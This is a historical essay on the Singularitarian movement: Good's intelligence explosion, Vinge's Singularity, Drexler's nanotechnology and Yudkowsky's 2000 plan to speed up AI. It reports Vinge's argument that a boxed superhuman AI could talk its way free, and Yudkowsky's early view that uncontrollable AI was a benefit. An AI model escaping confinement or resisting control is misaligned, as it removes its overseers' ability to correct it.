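# The Singularitarian programme: superhuman intelligence as an answer to technological risk

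## Superhuman intelligence and nanotechnology before 2000

Singularitarianism was a small movement, formed around 2000, whose members wanted humanity to quickly create a mind more intelligent than any human being, an event they called the Singularity. Much of their case was about safety. They thought new technologies would soon put enormous destructive power within many people's reach, and that such a mind might cope where human politics would not. They most feared a war fought with the products of molecular nanotechnology, a proposed method of building objects atom by atom.

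The movement's chief writer was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American theorist of artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make machines do what people do by thinking. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of thinking about catastrophic risk from AI, reports that he considers most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete. His texts from those years are therefore good evidence only of what he believed at the time.

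The Singularitarians combined two ideas that were older than their movement. People had speculated seriously about superhuman machines since the 1950s, and molecular nanotechnology became widely known in 1986.

### The intelligence explosion

In 1951 Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes the remark (Muehlhauser, 2012). The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, proposed a mechanism by which machines could outstrip people.

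In an early version of the argument, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from the lizard to a human baby would then cost many times more money, but getting from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would cost only a little more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing. He also wanted there to be a single machine in the end, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, he thought the remaining hope of explosive progress lay in "specially bred men and women".

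The version that everybody quotes comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs as follows.

1. Suppose someone builds an "ultraintelligent machine", meaning one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design better machines than people can.
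3. Those machines can design better ones still. There follows an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The argument depends mostly on the third step. The first two yield one improved machine. For an explosion, each improvement must also make the next one easy enough that the gains continue, and Good wrote that this would "unquestionably" happen without giving a reason. His colleague B. V. Bowden saw no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence when people could make human brains in the usual way. Good replied with a guess about cost: if a machine of ordinary ability were possible, an ultraintelligent one would probably be possible at double the price. His guesses about dates,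 1978 in the 1962 chapter and "more probable than not" within the twentieth century in the 1965 paper, were too early.

The paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." This sentence states the Singularitarian thesis thirty-five years early, and it matters as much for the later movement as the paper's argument does. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary film-maker James Barrat takes Good to have had the nuclear arms race, pollution and war in mind. Barrat also complains that people who quote the argument usually leave out both the opening sentence and the condition about docility. *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, an online collection at organism.earth, keeps the sentence but drops the condition.

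Good later changed his mind. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among papers kept by Good's former assistant, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings.

### Vinge's Singularity

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge named the event, using the word "singularity" in print by 1983. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) set out the idea at length and predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

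Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single entity. A person and a computer might become so closely connected that the pair counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain itself. The first three routes depended heavily on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his predicted dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware over the previous decades.

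Vinge expected upheaval by analogy with the human advantage over other animals. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to test each variation in the world. Humans can run such tests in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran them faster still would outpace humans in the same way, and Vinge thought human forecasts would be worthless past that point. He regarded the superhuman mind as the essence of the Singularity, so rapid technical progress without one would not qualify.

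Vinge considered that the Singularity might never happen. Some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, in which case the hardware of 1993 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. He said the sign of this would be hardware progress levelling off in the early 2000s. But he did not believe anyone could prevent a Singularity that was technically possible, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and a country that forbids such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

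He also did not trust confinement. He compared it to being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your time, he argued, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. The other method was to build rules into the machine's mind, but he thought rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival. He listed extinction among the possible outcomes. His arguments rest on imagined cases and a general view of human rivalry, without measurements, and Burden and colleagues class all such work of the period as pure speculation. Still, the argument from competition came up again in almost every later dispute about whether to stop development.

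Vinge thought that if the Singularity was coming anyway, people might at least choose how it began. He turned to intelligence amplification (IA), which would raise human intelligence by electronic, biological or other means rather than build a new mind from nothing, as an AI project would. He thought IA was much easier because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in human beings. Some of his proposals were modest, such as letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments and treating the Internet as a combined human and machine tool. Of everything on his list, he thought the Internet might reach the Singularity first. Other proposals involved surgery. A link into the brain carrying even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients. A link through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but only if scientists first learned the fine structure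 of the visual system and could place a web of electrodes with great precision.

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would prove clearly safer, but he admitted that he could not show this. Amplifying a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans have also evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind designed from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced human one. He was sure only that IA deserved consideration and might give people more options.

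### Assemblers, grey goo and nanowar

Vinge was answering the engineer K. Eric Drexler, an advocate of confinement whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced most of its readers to nanotechnology. Drexler used the word for what the philosopher Max More (2001) defined in a glossary as the technology of "precisely-constructed molecular-scale machines". This is narrower than the current meaning, which includes much ordinary materials science.

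The central machine is the assembler, a device of molecular size that holds reactive molecules and brings them together so that chemical bonds form at chosen points. Living cells already contain a similar machine, the ribosome, which reads instructions from a strand of RNA and links amino acids one after another into a protein. Drexler proposed machines that would work with a far wider range of materials and build almost any stable structure. Chemists and engineers long disputed whether anyone could make such a device.

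A single assembler would be useless for making anything large because it handles so few atoms at a time. Drexler's solution was to have assemblers build more assemblers. He gave the example of a replicator that copies itself in a thousand seconds. In ten hours it would double thirty-six times, producing about 68 billion replicators. With unlimited raw material and energy, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Both would run out, but such rapid growth explains why self-replication makes nanotechnology frightening as well as cheap.

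Molecular nanotechnology poses two separate dangers. "Grey goo" is Drexler's nickname for replicators that escape control and copy themselves until they have consumed the living world. This could happen without anyone intending it, but careful engineers could do a lot to prevent it, for instance by designing replicators that stop without a special ingredient not found in nature. Nanowar, the large-scale use of weapons made by molecular nanotechnology, does not require any replicator to escape control. It is deliberate, so safety features would be little help against designers who mean to do harm. A state with working assemblers could quickly make weapons in great numbers, and a rival who saw this coming would have a motive to strike first.

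At their worst, both would be existential risks, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought into use a little later for dangers of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The Singularitarians worried mainly about nanowar. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) called it the "leading candidate" among the misfortunes that could happen to a young intelligent species.

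### The Extropians

People who took both superhuman intelligence and nanotechnology seriously met largely on the electronic mailing list of the Extropians, which was running by 1992. The Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use science and technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) listed their aims as greater intelligence, an indefinite lifespan and the removal of political, cultural and biological limits on the individual. They were strongly libertarian. They distrusted "coercive central control by self-proclaimed experts" and preferred voluntary exchange and many small experiments. The Observer (1995), a British newspaper, listed Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek, comic books and cryonics among their influences, and reported that they had their own T-shirts and handshake. Some took new names, including More, who was previously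 called Max O'Connor.

The glossary that More kept for the group gives a fair idea of what its members expected. It includes the Singularity, powered by nanotechnology, neuroscience, AI "and perhaps uploading", which means running a copy of a particular human brain as software. More's entry calls uploading a "transfer" of the personality, which assumes that the copy would be the same person. The glossary also includes "disasterbation", a word from 1993 for idle fantasies about catastrophe that ignore how likely it is or what might prevent it, and "Rif", a follower of Jeremy Rifkin, the American campaigner against genetic engineering. People who used these terms were unlikely to respond to the dangers of nanotechnology by asking a government to ban it.

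A list member who called himself Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 to mean someone who believed that technological progress would bring about a singularity in human history. Yudkowsky says, in an account reproduced on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, that Plus "didn't do much with it" and later let him have the word. In 2000, Yudkowsky redefined it to mean an activist.

### Yudkowsky before 2000

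In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message to the list, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled opening a library book of Vinge's stories and reading that human history would reach a point where "extrapolation breaks down". He first thought that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

A few months after that he wrote an essay, "Staring into the Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996) announced it to the list in November of that year as an attempt to drive home how incomprehensible a smarter being would be, and it came with an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. The blogger Laurel Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied out its opening as it stood some years later. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years because researchers put in two years of work. Now let the researchers be AIs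 running on those computers. After two years their speed doubles, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year, the next takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In theory, the speed becomes infinite after four years. This version of the essay put the date at 2021, and Yudkowsky added, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner."

When Yudkowsky first made the argument on the list, Robin Hanson (1996), later a well-known economist, replied in two lines that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that computer power doubles every two *subjective* years. The second objection is more damaging. The series adds up to four years only if thinking time is the only limit on hardware progress, but chip-makers also have to build factories and wait for the results of physical tests, which do not go faster when the researcher thinks faster.

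More had a different doubt. He fully expected AI to reach human level at some point but did not see why it should immediately surpass it. Replying in *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) dropped the simple doubling and described the growth of a "seed AI", a program that starts below human level and redesigns itself. A more intelligent program can write more efficient code for itself, which makes it more intelligent still on the same hardware. Whether this growth continues depends on how large a further gain each gain in intelligence produces. If each gain produces another half as large, the total comes to only twice the first gain and the program stalls. If each produces one at least as large, growth continues until something else stops it.

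Yudkowsky guessed that the program would stall somewhere below human level, while it could not yet understand its own architecture, and then jump sharply past us. He acknowledged that human beings all have roughly the same intelligence, which might mark a barrier for any mind. He answered that people do not wire their own brains, so the human case is weak evidence about a program that can rewrite itself. He wrote twice, "Max More, as I said, could be right." Nobody in 1998 had a self-improving program to test either view on.

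He was also interested in IA. Along with the 1996 essay he published a page on what he named Algernon's Law, after the mouse with surgically raised intelligence in Daniel Keyes's story. He argued that any simple enhancement of the human mind must be a net disadvantage in evolutionary terms, because natural selection would otherwise have made the change already. Enhancement is still possible under this law, since a person today may gladly accept a drawback that an ancestor could not, such as a brain that needs more food.

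By then he was distancing himself from the Extropians as a group. A list member posting as Twirlip of Greymist (1996) quoted his advice to avoid the word "Extropian" when writing to outsiders, because "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon".

In these years he did not treat superhuman AI as a threat to be averted. At first he was sure that superintelligent beings, which he called "the Powers", would be ethical, and that he would therefore survive and become one. In the 1998 message he still expected them to be ethical but no longer thought this would stop them from taking human beings apart for spare atoms. Even so, he wrote that his commitment would be much the same whether the probabilities in question were 0% or 90%, and that if humanity died giving birth to something greater, that was not so horrible. "Sooner or later, some generation will face the choice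 between Singularity and extinction," he told the list, and he saw no reason to delay the choice.

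## The plan of 2000: a superhuman mind before nanotechnology

In March 1999 a mailing list opened for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity. Its charter, *LIST*, committed subscribers to doing so "as fast as possible" and limited discussion to specific efforts and immediate choices. On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky gave them a programme in two long documents. "The Singularitarian Principles" explained who they were and what they believed, and *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) laid out a path from a new programming language to a self-improving AI. Announcing the Plan to the Extropians in *SITE*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote, "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010."

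He revised both documents in April 2001. By then he had co-founded the Singularity Institute and begun to work on "Friendly AI", an AI whose goals are benevolent and stay that way. He probably added the remarks about Friendly AI to the Principles that year. He had also come to think that much of the Plan was obsolete, because a small private team might build a seed AI without a whole industry behind it.

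### Who counted as a Singularitarian

Yudkowsky had first tried to write principles strict enough to identify a Singularitarian in every possible case, even if the Singularitarian was an AI. Only four met that standard, and he called them definitional.

The principle named Singularity concerns what a person expects the event to be. Some people expected economic growth fast enough to end poverty, and others expected the planet's whole mass to become computers. Yudkowsky thought both groups should spend their effort in much the same way because they wanted the same event, although in practice the dream of a superhuman mind changes the people who hold it. The principle named Activism requires a Singularitarian to act, and he graded this on a scale: someone who helps when a chance comes up is 25% of the way there, someone who looks for chances is at 50%, and someone who makes plans and creates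 chances is at 80%. *Singularitarianism*, by steven0461, Trenor and Sotala, records that writers outside the movement later used "Singularitarian" for anyone who predicts a Singularity, and that Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

Under the principle of Ultratechnology, the Singularity is a natural event that people cause with machinery. A new philosophy of life does not count, however wise it makes its followers, because greater-than-human intelligence requires better hardware. Yudkowsky let religious believers join if they kept their beliefs out of the engineering and did not call the Singularity Armageddon. He was strict about this because he expected cranks to arrive as soon as the movement went public.

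Globalism requires a Singularitarian to accept the same fate as everyone else. Someone who wants a Singularity so that they can be uploaded first and leave the rest of humanity behind is not a Singularitarian. Globalism does not require altruism. A Singularitarian can want to become a god, as long as they think everybody should have the same opportunity, and can expect the Singularity to exterminate humanity, as long as they don't expect to be spared.

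The definition did not require a Singularitarian to think the Singularity would be safe. Yudkowsky gave the reasons for wanting it in the remaining principles, which he called descriptive and which a member could reject. Under "Apotheosis", he offered the hope of unlimited life and growth for every human being and an end to the 150,000 deaths that occur each day. He made the argument from survival under "Solidarity".

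### The argument for hurrying

Put together from the two documents, the argument has seven steps.

1. Sooner or later someone will build either a superweapon or a superintelligence.
2. Humanity cannot avoid both. It can only choose which comes first.
3. Nanotechnology is the likeliest superweapon. If it comes first, it will probably lead to a war that could kill everyone.
4. A superintelligence can have a conscience, which a weapon cannot, and it could prevent such a war.
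5. Bans do not help, because they leave the work to rogue states and terrorists.
6. Among the routes to superintelligence, only AI can realistically beat nanotechnology, and only with extra effort.
7. People should therefore speed up AI.

Yudkowsky gave three arguments for the first step. If humanity lasts another thousand years, somebody will alter a human brain or write an AI, whatever safeguards are in place. In a million years, even evolution would produce a superintelligence. And if a species could continue forever with minds like ours, an older species would already have done so and filled the universe, including the Earth. The last argument is weaker than it looks, because a successful superintelligence should have filled the universe too. Yudkowsky admitted that he could think of no outcome for an intelligent species that was consistent with the lack of any sign of others. An argument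 about the next thousand years also doesn't justify trying to finish by 2010.

The urgency comes mainly from the third step. Yudkowsky pictured powerful organisations racing to develop military nanotechnology, shutting rivals out, and immediately using it for blackmail or attack. Individuals inside and outside these organisations would try to seize it for themselves. He expected most of the Earth's population to become casualties and saw a significant probability that nobody would survive. He thought that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons lack them. He admitted that he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or what each would make possible. Although he had been thinking about nanotechnology since he was eleven, he found it hard to imagine exactly how the descent into chaos would happen.

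The fourth step is an assumption, and people challenged it before Yudkowsky published the Plan. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, Yudkowsky (1999) defended it against another list member, den Otter. Yudkowsky had written that AI and nanotechnology are equally destructive as weapons and that "the difference is that an AI can have a conscience". Den Otter replied that an AI certainly has a will, which makes it a far worse weapon because it can keep inventing ways through your defences. He called nanotechnology "just stupid goo", which people might trick or avoid. Yudkowsky answered that deliberately designed weapons worried him more than goo, and that once something can kill everybody, it hardly matters how much stronger something else is. This is a fair answer on destructive power, but it doesn't address den Otter's doubt about conscience.

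In the same message Yudkowsky admitted to some worry about "AI abuse", and added, "Maybe I don't worry enough." He was reassured by the sudden jump past human intelligence that he expected a seed AI to make. With luck, he wrote, the early versions would be too stupid to be a threat, the final ones would be too clever for anyone to control, and the intermediate ones would not last long enough to matter. He saw the inability to control the final versions as a benefit, because it meant that armies could not control them either.

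The claim that an AI *can* have a conscience becomes stronger in the Principles: "we can rely on it not being blindly destructive". Yudkowsky gave no reason for the change. The same document still allows that superintelligences may take human beings apart for atoms. For that case he repeated the view he had given the Extropians in 1998, that dying in the creation of something better is less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanowar. He now called this view "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god associated with destruction. People who accept it don't need the fourth step to be true, but people who simply want humanity to survive do.

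The power to prevent a war is also part of the fourth step, and the Plan includes it in its definition of success. Yudkowsky wrote that the goal was "at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe", where a transhuman is any mind beyond the human level. By this standard, a superhuman mind that could not stop a nanowar would not be the Singularity the movement wanted. That is a reasonable way to state an aim, but it does not show that the first superhuman mind would have such power.

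The second step, the claim that people can choose only the order, leaves out the possibility that a later superintelligence would be safer. Yudkowsky wrote that delay would not change humanity's basic options and would condemn many living people to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted to keep them. Gordon Worley took the danger more seriously in *Singularitarian FAQ*, a guide for newcomers that he edited after the idea of Friendly AI had appeared. He reported that Singularitarians at the time saw a high chance of the Singularity going wrong, because nobody had the experience to build a general intelligence safely. A stupid AI told to love its creator might turn the universe into copies of its creator, but he thought any serious project could easily prevent this. He was concerned instead about an "evil" AI that took all matter and energy for its own use.

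Worley still rejected delay. He argued that research brings the Singularity closer and also makes it safer, and that waiting would lead to millions of deaths. This argument works if safety research keeps up with other AI research. If it falls behind, an AI built in 2005 would be more dangerous than one built in 2020, so the date would matter as well as whether AI came before nanotechnology.

### Why not ban nanotechnology?

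Yudkowsky thought that developing nanotechnology would "inevitably lead to a planetwide and very short war", but he opposed banning or regulating it. He followed the rule of Nonsuppression, which says that Singularitarians do not use coercion to hold a technology back. He traced the rule to the movement's origins in anarcho-capitalism and libertarian science fiction, and to a general contempt for Luddites. He conceded that "an intellectual heritage isn't an argument" and offered four arguments for the rule.

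The practical argument against bans is that they backfire. If the Western democracies slow or forbid the research, rogue states or terrorist groups will do it, just as refusing to develop nuclear weapons could have handed victory to Hitler or, later, to Stalin. Yudkowsky favoured stopping dangerous technologies from spreading once they existed, but he called stopping their development suicide.

Yudkowsky did not believe that all would be well if the right side got nanotechnology first, although the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests it. In 1999 he had predicted that if the breakthrough came at Zyvex, an American company working on molecular nanotechnology, the United States government would confiscate everything. It would then conquer the world or keep the technology secret, or the secret would get out and somebody would launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. He expected this to end in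 dictatorship or nanowar. His objection to a ban was therefore modest. He could influence only some of the people who might develop nanotechnology, and since they were "probably the best of all evils", stopping them would leave its development to worse people.

Yudkowsky's next argument draws on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had attacked. For every person who loves AI and fears nanotechnology, he reasoned, there is probably one who loves nanotechnology and fears AI. He had seen people argue that. If each side sabotages the other, both lose, and less far-sighted organisations develop both technologies. Den Otter had called refraining from such attacks "good sportsmanship" and thought the race too important for it. Yudkowsky replied that attacking nanotechnologists would alienate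 everyone who might have helped him and invite reprisals against AI researchers. This is a good argument for a truce among a few dozen enthusiasts, but it does not show that governments should leave both technologies alone.

He summed up the political argument as "Don't drop a match in a fireworks factory." He argued that fear of technology spreads, and that a legislator who learned enough to regulate nanotechnology would also want to regulate AI and brain research. A "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would soon become a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill". This is a reason to oppose regulation only if one has already decided that AI should go ahead at full speed.

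Yudkowsky's last argument is ethical. He argued that humans, himself included, have evolved emotions and so cannot trust themselves to know which technologies to stop. For example, he did not know whether AI hardware would require nanotechnology research. He compared suppressing technologies to "trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires". He did not apply the same doubt to accelerating technologies, although someone who cannot tell which technology to stop may also be wrong about which one to accelerate.

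He made one exception to nonsuppression, taken from the anarcho-capitalist rule against initiating force. Nonsuppression did not protect anyone who deliberately acted against a Singularitarian's technology.

### The dates

To decide what to speed up, Yudkowsky needed to know how far away each technology was. He measured this in "Current Rate No Singularity" (CRNS) time, the year in which a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and nobody intervened. Each date also assumes that none of the other technologies has arrived. The date for uploading, for instance, assumes that there is no molecular nanotechnology, because nanotechnology would bring uploading much sooner. The dates therefore show how far each technology is from the present, but together they are not a forecast. Yudkowsky gave these figures in January 2000 as his best guesses.

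| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier |
| Adults with brains altered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2020 |
| Headbands that join a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| People altered as children begin to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 |

The nanotechnology date began with Drexler, whom *Wired* magazine had quoted in 1995 as predicting it for 2015. Yudkowsky mixed in other expert guesses and news since then. He arrived at a 95% chance that nanotechnology would come between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance of 2007 to 2015, and a midpoint of 2012. Reports of breakthroughs and large new investments then persuaded him to move the midpoint to 2010, or earlier. (No assembler appeared.)

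At the current rate AI would arrive in 2020, ten years after nanotechnology, so the movement had to bring it forward to 2010 at the latest, and preferably to 2005 in case nanotechnology came early. Yudkowsky called this range a deadline and said that it was not the most likely date. He ruled out uploading because it would have to come thirty years early and he judged it much harder to accelerate. He chose AI because he thought it easy to invest in and relatively easy to speed up. Its date alone was not enough to decide the choice, since the headbands had the same date and the altered adults an earlier one. He remarked in passing that he was leaving out where the numbers came from.

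One of the Plan's numbers, the 2040 date for uploading, has a source on record, but the source does not support it. In 1999 Yudkowsky attributed the date to a paper by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle. Den Otter checked and found that Merkle had instead written that with a billion dollars and the technology of the next ten to twenty years, scientists could determine the structure of a human brain. Yudkowsky looked again and agreed that the paper described a wiring diagram, which would help AI researchers but would not be an upload. He was sure that he had seen 2040 somewhere, and the date went into the Plan a few months later.

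The order mattered so much to Yudkowsky because he expected nanotechnology to bring weapons before any means of escape. In the same exchange he gave a second timeline, counted from the arrival of nanotechnology. He expected replicating weapons after three months, spaceships after six, shields against accidental grey goo after a year, a working lunar colony after two years and uploading after four. He thought there would never be shields against military replicators.

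### Choosing between futures

Yudkowsky called the art of picking actions by their effect on the future "navigation". You list the possible futures, estimate how probable each is under each action, multiply each probability by the value of that future, and add up the results for each action. In his example, Action 1 has a 30% probability of leading to nanowar and a 50% probability of leading to the Singularity, while for Action 2 the probabilities are 20% and 45%.

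He left the values open. Let the Singularity be worth +1, nanowar −*L*, and every other outcome 0. Then:

Value of action 1 = 0.50 − 0.30*L*

Value of action 2 = 0.45 − 0.20*L*

Action 2 is better when 0.10*L* is greater than 0.05, or when *L* is greater than 0.5. Anyone who thinks nanowar is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good should choose action 2, even though it makes the Singularity less likely. This fits the first rule on Yudkowsky's list, "Don't toast the planet". The example favours the more cautious action, so it is not an argument for racing.

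The probabilities do not add up to 100%. Some other outcome occurs 20% of the time under action 1 and 35% of the time under action 2. If those other outcomes include a peaceful world that could still reach a Singularity later, they are worth more than nothing, and action 2's advantage is even larger.

The example has no branch for a hostile AI and counts every Singularity as a success. Suppose instead that half of all Singularities turned out as badly as a nanowar. The chance of catastrophe would then be 55% under action 1 and 42.5% under action 2, the chance of a good Singularity would be 25% and 22.5% respectively, and action 2 would be better whenever *L* was greater than 0.2. This change affects the programme as a whole more than it affects this choice. An action that makes the Singularity more likely and nanowar less likely is plainly right if every Singularity is good, but if some are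 fatal, nobody can tell whether speeding up AI helps without estimating how many.

Yudkowsky never did the calculations for real decisions. He thought that rough comparisons, accurate to within a factor of ten, were enough to give clear advice, and that navigation was the wrong tool when small changes in the assumptions altered the answer. He took from the formalism a habit of asking how much an action shifts the probabilities. He applied it to people who preferred uploading to AI because a mind that began as a human baby might be kinder. Even if they were right, he wrote, sabotaging AI research for that reason would cause infighting that made both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely.

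### Open source, an industry and an institute

The Plan has fourteen technical stages, which Yudkowsky worked out backwards from the seed AI at the end. They begin with Flare, a programming language that did not yet exist. Aicore, a general architecture for AI programs, would come alongside it. A programmer would add a module for some subject, such as cash flow, and the program would apply its general planning and prediction abilities to that subject. Yudkowsky cited one precedent, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which had achieved results in fields from game-playing to chip design.

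Yudkowsky thought that building a mind was too large a job for any one project with a realistic budget, so others had to do most of the work. Aicore was to be open source, like the operating system Linux, so that anyone could read, use and improve the code. He expected it to attract volunteers because it was exciting and companies because it made money. The product he had in mind was a tool for programmers. People have a visual cortex but no natural sense for code, and he compared a programmer to a blind person painting a picture pixel by pixel. An AI with such a sense could find bugs and cut the cost of software, which at the time absorbed a large part of American business investment. It would also be learning the skill a seed AI needs to rewrite itself. He hoped for an industry that would grow as fast as the World Wide Web had.

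A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would pay for the first prototype and later for the seed AI itself, which would run on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky estimated that the institute needed about $100,000 to start and access to $300,000 to last three years, with one developer working on Flare and himself on Aicore. He hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would provide funding later. He did not want to run the institute. He wanted to be "the Drexler of transhuman AI", and he thought that his existing ideas were enough to reach the goal, though he expected to laugh at them in five years. He knew that these were small means for making a technology arrive ten years early, and wrote that two full-time programmers were unlikely to bring about the Singularity. The institute was meant to attract more money and people.

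The Plan also covers politics, mainly as something to avoid. In the easiest path to the Singularity, politicians would leave the movement alone and television would not cover it. Yudkowsky doubted that this could last, because someone was bound to spread such a powerful idea. Under the Plan, the movement should oppose any attempt by governments to regulate AI and, if that failed, evade the rules. It should keep copies of its work offshore, be ready to move to Australia or even China, and be able to go underground, with anonymous programmers sending in encrypted code. In 1999 Yudkowsky had noted that AI was well suited to secret work, because a group might link up ordinary home computers and try running its AI on those, while brain surgery needs a hospital and uploading needs a laboratory too big to hide.

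### If nanotechnology came first

Yudkowsky considered it quite possible that the movement would lose the race, so he also proposed survival stations in space, where some people would live through a nanowar or an outbreak of grey goo. The stations had to support life indefinitely, hold enough people to grow into a new culture, stay out of the line of fire, and exist before military nanotechnology did. He wanted as much of the design work as possible done beforehand, to shorten the gap between the invention of nanotechnology and the launch of the stations. Yudkowsky put the survival of the species ahead of the survival of any individual, including himself. He thought that somebody would eventually write an AI as long as some intelligent life remained in the Solar System.

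His preferred fallback was a seed AI that programmers would design in advance but could not run until nanocomputers existed. He expected these enormously powerful machines to be among the first products of nanotechnology. The AI would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities, as Deep Blue did when it beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He recalled that Deep Blue examined two billion moves a second, while Kasparov examined two; the computer's actual speed was about 200 million. With the design ready, the dangerous interval between nanotechnology and the Singularity would be little longer than the time needed to build the first nanocomputer. He left open whether search alone could produce human intelligence, but he thought evolution's record made it worth trying.

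Worley described a cruder version, which was to try all possible code until a Friendly AI turned up. He expected this to be possible by 2040 at the latest and called it a last resort. It would require some way to recognise a Friendly AI before any of the other kinds did harm.

If both of those failed, the fallback was "emergency neurotranscendence". Surgeons would attach nanotechnological devices to the neurons of a living brain, hoping to make someone clever enough to write the seed AI or rescue humanity in some other way. Yudkowsky recognised that nanotechnological weapons would probably come first, because machines that work safely inside a body are far more advanced than weapons that work in the open air. The movement would have to prepare the designs ahead of time, hope that whoever controlled nanotechnology would be generous, or compromise on safety.

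Yudkowsky also had gentler proposals. People might learn to spot their own rationalisations by watching live images of their brains, and a group known for being hard to corrupt might one day be trusted with nanotechnology, though he gave this only a slight chance. If fear of nanotechnology set off a nuclear war, he expected some people to survive, perhaps in Australia, and face the same race again in ten to fifty years. He suggested leaving them a record of what people had learned about AI, so that AI would have a better start next time.

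### The institute's version of the argument

One of the rules of navigation was "Don't meddle", by which Yudkowsky meant that Singularitarians should not get drawn into problems of sociology or politics. The rule was based on the leverage argument, which claims that raising the intelligence available to humanity reduces technological risk more per unit of effort than working on each risk directly. The Singularity Institute took up the same idea in its introductory pages. A blog post, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), quotes the institute describing itself as a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity".

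The institute explained the mechanism most fully in a page that a blogger later copied as *What is the Singularity?* (2010). It argued that all technology comes from intelligence, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop of the kind Good had described. An AI that rewrites its own code is the clearest case, but people with brain implants who design the next generation of implants would create the same loop more slowly. The institute also argued that a small change in a mind can have very large effects. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the two species' DNA is 98.4% similar. In a genome of three billion base pairs, the difference is at most twelve million bytes of "software", which the institute credited with the whole of civilisation.

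This explains why someone might put all available effort into intelligence. But it is incomplete as an argument about risk, because the loop would improve weapons as readily as defences. The loop lowers risk only if the smarter minds want to lower it, and Yudkowsky assumed that they would.

Another of the institute's pages, "Why Work Toward the Singularity?", discusses which problems a superintelligence could solve. Technology Liberation Front's *Singularity Summit 09* (2009) quotes it at length. The institute thought it impossible to set an upper limit, since a superintelligence might find a simple way round any obstacle that humans believed to be final. As a lower limit, it proposed that a smarter mind can probably solve any problem that people can see how to solve with more or faster human thinking. This rule is sensible for problems such as producing food. It doesn't help with nanotechnological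 weapons, the case that mattered most to the movement, because Yudkowsky could see no defence against them that human thinking could produce. He had to hope for a solution that no human had thought of.

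## The Singularity Institute and the turn to Friendly AI, 2000–2004

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel). The Atkinses funded the institute, and its purpose was to speed up the development of AI. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology published by Timelines, the institute's tax form gave its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky was then only beginning to ask how an AI could fail to be friendly. By 2004 he thought that anyone who built a self-improving AI without solving that problem would probably kill everybody.

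### A private team instead of an industry

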